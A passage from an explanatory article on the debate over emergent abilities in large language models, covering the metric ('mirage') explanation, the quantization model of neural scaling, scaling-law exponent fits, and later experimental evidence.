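# The quantization model and the debate over emergent abilities in large language models

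## What are emergent abilities, and could they be an effect of scoring?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As developers have made these models larger, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computing power, the predictions have improved steadily, but particular skills have not always done so. By 2022, researchers had collected dozens of cases in which small models and much larger ones failed a test equally badly, but a still larger one did well. They called these skills emergent abilities.

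The cases worry people who study AI safety, because a dangerous skill might also appear without warning signs in earlier models. But a group at Stanford University argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how tests score answers. The quantization model, also from 2023, is a different account, in which models learn skills in discrete steps that mostly disappear when results are averaged.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a text, the model gives each possible token a probability of coming next. The loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Better predictions have lower loss. For example, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. As parameters, data or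 training steps increase, average loss falls roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase shrinks it by about the same factor. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.

### The definition and its main examples

Scaling laws for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed out that scores on individual tests can behave quite differently. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As scale increases, the score stays at the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above that level. Extrapolating from the small models' scores alone would therefore predict no improvement.

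Arithmetic is the best-known case. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The pattern is similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing and models of 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

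Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences, show how such a curve can mislead. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 failed to beat chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the same basic design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale had been enough.

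Wei and colleagues did not treat these thresholds as fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, though both are more than twice its size. Better data or a better design can evidently make an ability appear in a smaller model.

The debate that followed is about sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness is the apparently instantaneous change from absent to present, and unpredictability means that nobody could say beforehand at what scale the change would come. Either can occur without the other, since a steep curve is predictable to someone who knows its formula, and a gradual one can still start at a point that nobody foresaw.

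### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that strict scoring could hide progress. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, a model can improve for a long time without scoring a point. On six tasks, they found that loss fell as small models got larger, even while scores stayed near chance. They considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tests, which don't require long answers.

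The Stanford group made a quantitative argument out of the same suspicion. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a family of models whose loss per token falls smoothly as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative exponent. Turning the loss back into a probability gives the chance of getting one token right, exp(−loss), which creeps up towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the right answer is L tokens long and that only a perfect answer counts, a rule known as exact match. If the errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the one-token chance multiplied by itself L times:

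accuracy ≈ exp(−loss)^L

Nothing in this formula jumps. But while the one-token chance is middling, the exponent keeps accuracy near the floor, and most of the visible gain comes late. Three imaginary models of increasing size make the point:

| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
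| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Each step up in model size removes, on average, one wrong token from a five-token answer, but exact match on the same answers rises by 14 percentage points at the first step and 42 at the next. This contrast is greater with ten-token answers.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. The weakest model in the table gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and a reader of the graph will conclude that it cannot do the task at all. Testing only a few large models exaggerates the effect further, because the graph lacks the points in between.

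Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the answer may be a single letter. The usual rule gives a model one point if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. With two options, if the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score on that question rises from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

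Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, and claim only that the curves from their formula resemble the published ones. Berti and colleagues correctly point out that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical tests for this resemblance, so the case that emergence is an effect of scoring rests on the experiments.

### Testing the metric explanation

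Schaeffer and colleagues started with GPT-3 because anyone could query it. They gave two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to its four available sizes, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's answer from the right one, and performance improved steadily with model size instead. When they generated more test questions, every model did better than chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

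This is good evidence that the small models had some trace of the skill, but weaker evidence that the skill improves smoothly with size. The fourth model was 26 times the size of the third, and the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had located GPT-3's first arithmetic jump, was not available.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away but is off by 7,000. They object, too, that the results from the enlarged test are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. This is a fair objection about sharpness, because such a rise matters a great deal to someone who needs correct sums. It is a weaker objection about predictability, because if accuracy really follows the formula, a forecaster can predict the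 rise by measuring loss per token in small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues next ran a broader test on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, with results for several model families under 39 preferred metrics. They reasoned that if abilities truly emerge, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric. They looked for jumps using an existing emergence score, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared step). At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence.

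Berti and colleagues think the threshold for emergence, a score of 100, is too high. They give the example of four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task. Dividing the 85-point gap between the lowest and highest results by the typical step of 10 points gives a score of 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. Even results of 1%, 2%, 3% and 90% would score only 89. A count based on this score could therefore miss many real jumps.

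It does not invalidate the whole analysis, however, because Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, without using a score. On that list, emergence appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of cases. That percentage is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since some concentration would then be expected. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so a real jump could also have appeared under other metrics.

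They also deliberately produced jumps in computer vision, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every image in a set was classified correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language task.

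Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to result from the analysis. Much of the evidence from MMLU and Word in Context comes from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which they could not access. They also acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and that this could itself have a threshold.

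### Jumps that survive a smoother score

A jump under a metric that gives partial credit is strong evidence against the metric explanation only if the metric is also smooth. Wei and colleagues had already found such jumps for several tasks, and Berti and colleagues cite modified arithmetic, transliteration and French–English translation as cases where partial credit did not remove the jump. But some partial-credit metrics are not smooth. BLEU and ROUGE, two common ones, compare the words of an answer with those of a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so a jump under either is weak evidence against the metric explanation.

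Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score, a better measure, to rescore BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under the multiple-choice rule, and the jumps disappeared.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a flaw in that interpretation of the result. A model that knows nothing can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A all of its probability has an expected Brier score of 1.5 in the usual multi-option form, where lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. Du and colleagues calculated the score for an even spread on the four LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model had beaten it. They had to infer how the scores were scaled, but if they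 were right, most of the smooth improvement was a decline in misplaced confidence, and the ability itself still appeared only in the largest model.

They also ran their own experiments at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text. They saved copies throughout training and plotted test performance against training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), it stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained.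 The Brier score did improve before that point, but it was still worse than the 0.75 that an even guess would score.

Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat until loss falls below 2.2 and then climbs gradually, a milder change than the leaps reported in 2022. The flat stretch is still the main difficulty for forecasters, and using a continuous score did not remove it here. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four tests. Their scores gave no sign of the improvement that occurs below a loss of 2.2.

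The figure of 2.2 is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how a system divides it into tokens. Loss values from different projects therefore can't be compared directly. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and others, who continued training a Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text, with or without some English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain.

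### What researchers have found since

Later work has made the strict version of each original position harder to defend. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied the role of chance, which most scaling graphs leave out because researchers usually train one model at each size. They trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 different seeds (random starting points) at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A graph with one run per size can therefore show either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds used.

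The split remained under a continuous score based on the loss of the worst token in each answer. It also appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and retrained it from 80 seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, losses on the exam fell into distinct clusters. Models in the lower-scoring group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned the multiple-choice format. The experiment therefore supports all-or-nothing learning of how to answer an exam question, but not of the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

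Sharp changes have also appeared in loss. Berti and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models memorised almost none of the biographical facts until model size, or the share of biographies in the mixture, passed a threshold, and the transition was visible in loss on held-out text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary. Those breaks occurred during the training of small models, so they are relevant to whether learning can be abrupt but provide little evidence about changes between model sizes.

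Newer evidence also suggests that abilities improve smoothly with scale. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many models may hide sharp transitions within each family, since thresholds at different sizes would average out into a gradual slope. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a more telling result from DataDecide, a testbed of models trained on 25 different collections of text. Continuous measures based on likelihood made results on MMLU and several other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's computation. MMLU was one of the original examples of emergence, so this result is good support for the advice to use smoother measures.

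The most recent large survey, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and inside single models during training. The evidence seems to support this. Scoring long answers by exact match makes smooth progress look like a jump, so any claim of emergence that rests on it alone is weak. But the tipping points on MMLU and the split between seeds need some further explanation.

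Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric. They singled out the quantization model as an interesting hypothesis about what could cause the real jumps. Under this hypothesis, a task may need several discrete skills at once, and a larger model is more likely to have them all.

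## How can many sudden steps add up to a smooth loss curve?

Average loss covers millions of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if a model improves suddenly at each kind of prediction. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to build a theory that also gives the shape of the curve. It proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, each of which the model has either learned or not. The paper calls these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete packets. One quantum might be a single fact, and another might be the skill of continuing a numerical sequence. The name is unrelated to the low-precision arithmetic that engineers also call quantization.

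### The hypothesis and the power law

The quantization hypothesis has three parts. Prediction problems such as language modelling break down into quanta, and a model's performance depends on which of them it has learned. Some quanta reduce average loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so a larger model simply gets further down the same list. Finally, the use frequencies of the quanta (the share of predictions that each one helps with) follow a power law. For the quantum in k-th place on the list, the use frequency is

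p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall. With α = 1, a model needs the second quantum a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

Suppose that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its own predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of a on the predictions they cover and b on all the others:

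average loss = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that the model can't yet handle. Replacing it with an integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity gives n^−α/α, so the loss above the floor a is proportional to n^−α.

In this example, α = 1 and the loss is 1 bit before learning and 0 after. One bit is the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers, which equals 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used so far.

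| Quanta learned | Average loss (bits) | Fall in average loss from learning the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

Learning the eleventh quantum removes the entire one bit of loss on each prediction that needs it. But only about one prediction in 200 needs it, so the average loss falls by 0.005 bits, which would be hard to see on a graph.

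The result doesn't require every quantum to remove the same amount of loss. Michaud and colleagues also considered a model that, before it learns a quantum, predicts the answer from how common it is, without using the context. Rare quanta then remove more loss than common ones, and the curve is still a power law apart from a small logarithmic correction. The result depends much more on the third part of the hypothesis, that the quanta's frequencies follow a power law. If each quantum were instead half as common as the one before, the excess loss would halve with every quantum learned and so fall exponentially. Discrete learning alone therefore does not explain scaling laws, because the power law in the loss comes from the power law assumed for the frequencies.

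### From quanta to parameters and data

Scaling laws relate loss to parameters and data, so the theory also needs a rule for how many quanta a model of a given size can learn. Michaud and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number learned, n, is then proportional to the number of parameters N, and excess loss falls as N^−α.

For data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network must see a threshold number of examples of a quantum before it can learn that quantum. If the threshold is 100 and a quantum helps with one prediction in a million, the training set must contain about 100 million predictions. With a training set of size D, the rarest quantum the network learns is one that just meets the threshold, so the number of quanta learned, n, grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The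 same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Adding data therefore reduces loss more slowly than adding parameters. With α = 1, ten times the parameters would cut excess loss to a tenth, as long as data was plentiful. Ten times the data would cut it only to about a third, because each further quantum is rarer and takes more text to learn.

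These assumptions are crude. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, but in their model extra parameters only make room for more quanta. They also treat the quanta as independent, though some skills probably build on others.

### An artificial task with known skills

To find out whether real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues devised a task called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew all the skills in advance. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position indicates which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask has its own three positions among the remaining 100 digits, and the answer is 0 if the sum of the digits there is even and 1 if it is odd. If the three digits are 1, 0 and 1, for example, the answer is 0. The network has to learn from examples which positions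 matter. The researchers used α = 0.4, which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports experiments on simple networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Separate runs varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, as networks, training sets or training times grew. On each subtask, loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

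Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this contrast in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks. The average loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the drop on a typical subtask. They also ran scaling tests at three values of α. The exponents for parameters came within 6% of the theory, but those for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve was fitted.

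*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why a subtask's loss drops so suddenly. It uses a simplified network in which each skill's strength is the product of two trainable numbers, which stand in for two layers. While both numbers are small, neither has much effect on the output, so training changes them slowly. As they grow, each speeds up the growth of the other, and the skill's strength follows an S-shaped curve. A skill that is half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed. Nam and colleagues rigorously derived the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues from this model. After they adjusted one constant to match the first skill, the model also predicted when an ordinary two-layer network would learn the next four.

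The original experiment matched the theory less closely. Learning time should have scaled with subtask frequency p as p^−1, but it scaled as p^−0.81, so the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. Loss fell as a power of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap, since using 0.81 in the derivation gives about 0.35. Some of the rest may arise because the experiment had only 500 subtasks, while the formula assumes infinitely many, each rarer than the last.

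The data exponent was also well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this is because they measured each run at its lowest average loss, which came before the network had learned some of the rare subtasks. When they included subtasks learned later, the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted. The parameter exponent was a little below α when α was small and above it when α was large.

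A more basic limitation is that parity is an unusually favourable case for the theory. A network that has found two of the three positions still does no better than chance, because the third digit decides whether the sum is odd or even. Sudden drops in loss are therefore to be expected. The experiment shows that sharp steps can add up to a smooth power law, but language may contain many skills for which partial learning is useful. Minniti and colleagues likewise warn that complex skills may develop gradually, and they have not tested their framework on natural language.

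### How well the power law fits language models

The smooth scaling of language models is weak evidence for quanta, because other mechanisms can produce it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives scaling laws from two statistical properties of text, and cites Barkeshli and others, who found power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power law. A better test is to look for the quanta themselves and count how often a model uses them.

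Michaud and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, by comparing gradients. The gradient for a prediction lists how the loss on it would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should be similar. The researchers took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model had given a probability of at least 90% and used a clustering algorithm to group them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, every token continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed.

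If each group corresponds to a quantum, group sizes should follow the same power law as use frequencies. Excluding the largest model, which did not fit the trend, the average loss of the Pythia models fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. The theory therefore predicts a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot of group size against rank. The measured slope was about −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

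The estimated slope of −1.24, give or take 0.2, is compatible with the predicted one, but it allows α to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on multitask sparse parity, where the true value was −1.4. The predicted slope is debatable too, because 0.083 describes the fall of the whole loss, while the theory is about the excess above a floor. Studies that subtract a floor often find a parameter exponent of around 0.34, which would imply a slope of −1.34. Michaud (2023), in a talk also called *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, said it was "kind of complicated" whether the theory describes language modelling.

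The quantization model can be tested without finding any quanta, by comparing scaling exponents. If excess loss falls as a power law in parameters with exponent α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). The best-known estimates come from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which fitted a formula with a floor, a parameter term and a data term to more than 400 training runs. The fitted exponents were 0.339 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.253 for data, and 0.285 for data. Michaud and colleagues noted that the fitted data exponent was slightly closer to their prediction than to the equal exponents proposed in other theories, but they considered the published results too messy to settle the question.

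A later refit removed that modest support. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and repeated the fit. They got exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. Given that parameter exponent, the theory predicts 0.258 for data, about five standard errors below the fitted value, while equal exponents fit well. The Chinchilla team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them.

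Newer training runs give mixed results. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (*Skaling*, 2026) analysed 404 existing runs, called Farseer, and 134 of their own, called SK-Grid. They fitted the Chinchilla formula and a coupled formula, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size. The table shows how fast loss falls with model size or data when the other is plentiful. It also gives the theory's prediction, calculated from the parameter exponent.

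| Training runs and formula | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Farseer, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Farseer, coupled formula | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
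| SK-Grid, coupled formula | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The data exponent is higher than predicted in every row, though sometimes only slightly. On the Farseer runs, even which of the two exponents is larger depends on the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that predictions can vary widely even under a single formula. They fitted the same formula to four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data, and looked for alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one. When extended to larger models, these fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The refit removes a piece of support for the quantization model, but the exponents are too uncertain to refute it.

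The most favourable result for the theory comes from models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens. They fitted a formula from the quantization model in which parameters and data jointly limit the number of quanta learned. Its typical error was 0.0125, against 0.0265 for the Chinchilla formula, despite having one fewer adjustable constant. A version with a more flexible transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.0080. It also gave the best predictions for the largest amount of text when the researchers left those runs out of the fit.

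The Chinchilla formula fit poorly here because it implies that extra text helps small and large models equally, whereas large models gained more in the experiments. The quantization model explains this, since a small model with no room for more quanta can't benefit from more examples. But the formula from Videau and colleagues allows for this interaction without assuming anything about skills, so the better fit is only indirect evidence for quanta.

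## Does the quantization model reconcile the two sides?

The quantization model partly reconciles the two sides. It explains how average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, so scaling laws and emergent abilities are compatible. It doesn't settle whether skills in language models do appear suddenly, and for some tasks it contradicts the metric explanation.

### Average loss, single tasks and mechanisms

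Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between average loss over all text, performance on one task, and the mechanism inside the network that does the task.

| | Wei and colleagues | Metric explanation | Quantization model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Falls smoothly | Falls smoothly | Falls smoothly, as the sum of many small drops |
| Performance on one task | Can jump | Improves smoothly, unless the scoring creates a jump | Jumps if the task depends on one quantum, improves in stages if it depends on several |
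| Mechanism inside the model | No firm claim | No firm claim | Discrete modules, each either learned or not |

Everyone accepts the first row, but the second doesn't follow from it. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula assumes that loss per token falls smoothly, and they give scaling laws as one reason to expect this. But scaling laws describe the average loss over all text, while the formula needs the loss on the answers to one particular test. In the quantization model, the average loss falls smoothly even though the loss on any single task does not, so a scaling law alone doesn't show that each task improves smoothly. To show that, the metric explanation needs direct measurements, such as those on GPT-3's arithmetic.

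### Where the two accounts still conflict

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if it depends on several.

Suppose one task needs only the 100th quantum on the list. Another needs the quanta in places 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, each of which removes a fifth of the task's loss. The table shows what happens as models learn more quanta. Average loss is calculated as before, with α = 1, and both tasks are too rare to affect it noticeably.

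| Quanta learned | Average loss (bits) | Loss on the one-quantum task (bits) | Loss on the five-quantum task (bits) | Five-quantum task, credit only if all five are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two accounts largely agree on the five-quantum task, where loss falls in small stages and the only big jump is in the all-or-nothing score. They conflict on the one-quantum task, because the quantization model predicts a jump in the loss itself, which no continuous metric can remove, while the metric explanation predicts smooth improvement.

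Minniti and colleagues produced a clear polygenic curve in an artificial task. Each of their 32 subtasks combined two parities, one unique to it and one shared with other subtasks, and the answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned only the unique parity can determine the answer half the time and must otherwise guess, which gives an average loss of half a bit. In the example they highlight, loss fell to about that level, stayed there, and dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

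The spacing of the quanta matters as well as their number. If the five quanta in the example were in places 98 to 102, the task would look almost monogenic. Michaud and colleagues use this to explain why some BIG-Bench tasks improve steadily with scale and others improve in a sudden breakthrough. Steady tasks would rely on quanta spread widely along the list, and breakthrough tasks on one quantum or several close together.

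Michaud and colleagues first posted their paper in March 2023, a month before Schaeffer and colleagues posted theirs, so it was not written as a reply. In a later version that does respond, Michaud and colleagues grant that gradual scaling seems typical of language models, and describe the assumption that everything models learn is discrete as probably the paper's riskiest. They also suggest that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than a large number of highly polygenic tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues call the quanta idea "very interesting" but consider it an open question whether quanta explain emergent abilities. The version they describe, in which a task needs several quanta, resembles the last column of the table more than the one-quantum case.

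### Can several quanta explain gradual improvement?

In a January 2026 essay, Eric Michaud, the quantization paper's first author, replied to the metric explanation. He argued that gradual gains on a task may come from several quanta that models learn at different scales.

One of his examples uses multiple-choice data from Wei and colleagues. As models grew, the probabilities of the right and wrong options first rose together and later diverged. This suggests that models first learn to reply with one of the listed options and later learn which one is right.

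Suppose, for example, that a small model gives each of two options a probability of 1%, a medium one gives each 50%, and a large one gives the right option 90%. The loss on the right answer falls at each step, from 4.6 to 0.69 to 0.11. But 87% of the fall comes from the first step, which leaves the model no better at choosing between the two options.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes falling loss on the right answer as proof of gradual progress at the task itself. Du and colleagues found a similar problem with the Brier score, which improved when models merely became less overconfident. But the data only suggest that models learned two things at different times, and they could have learned each one gradually.

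Michaud himself worries that polygenicity lets the theory fit any loss curve. A defender can explain a sharp drop by saying that the task needs one quantum, and a gradual decline by saying that it needs many. Enough small steps can approximate any declining curve as closely as one likes. He also admits that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis.

That is a serious weakness, but some polygenic explanations can be tested. In the multiple-choice case, a researcher can measure the two components separately. The total probability on the listed options shows whether a model has learned the format, and the share of it on the right option shows whether the model can identify the right answer. Minniti and colleagues likewise knew which parities each subtask needed and could calculate the half-bit plateau exactly. An explanation by several quanta is testable when someone can identify the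 components without looking at the loss curve, which nobody can yet do for most predictions in ordinary text.

### Do individual predictions improve suddenly?

The most direct way to look for monogenic predictions is to measure the loss on single tokens. Michaud and colleagues did this for about 10 million tokens of test text, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it fell at several. So if quanta exist, most tokens are polygenic.

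Pythia's token losses also did not fall into two groups, unlike losses on the artificial parity task, where a network has either solved a subtask or not. Losses near zero were the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 3%.

Michaud and colleagues pointed out that even the sharp drops were uncertain evidence, because each model size had only one training run. Michaud later compared several seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found that many of the apparent jumps were partial progress, but some were not. This suggests that not all sharp curves are monogenic, though some remain good candidates.

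Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence of all-or-nothing outcomes in addition and MMLU, where models trained with different random seeds split into distinct groups. A statistical test confirmed the split in MMLU loss, while the same models' loss on their training text varied smoothly around a single peak. So runs with similar average loss can differ sharply in a particular skill, much as the quantization model would suggest.

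They found a similar split in grammar. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences that distinguish the two, models with three layers averaged about 70%. Models with six layers had settled on one rule or the other, so most training runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

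These results support discrete learning, but they fit the original theory only loosely. In the grammar experiment, both rules worked equally well on the training questions. In the addition experiment, one-layer models could be perfect on sums of the lengths they were trained on and still fail on longer ones. The splits therefore show which of several methods a network has found, whereas the theory says that networks learn quanta because they reduce training loss. The retrained MMLU models fit the theory better, since their training text included exam questions.

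Chance also poses a problem for the theory's fixed list of quanta. In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared abruptly when models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. Above that minimum, scale mainly changed the odds of success. Two networks of the same size can end up with different skills, so the rule that larger models get further down the same list can at best describe the average.

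### What happens beneath a smooth curve?

If most tokens are polygenic, their loss curves should contain several smaller breakthroughs. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a way to look for them. Training changes all of a network's parameters at once. The method splits this change into separate directions, estimates how much movement along each direction changed the loss on each token, and groups tokens whose curves along a direction are similar. A token can belong to different groups in different directions, so the method can find several skills behind one prediction.

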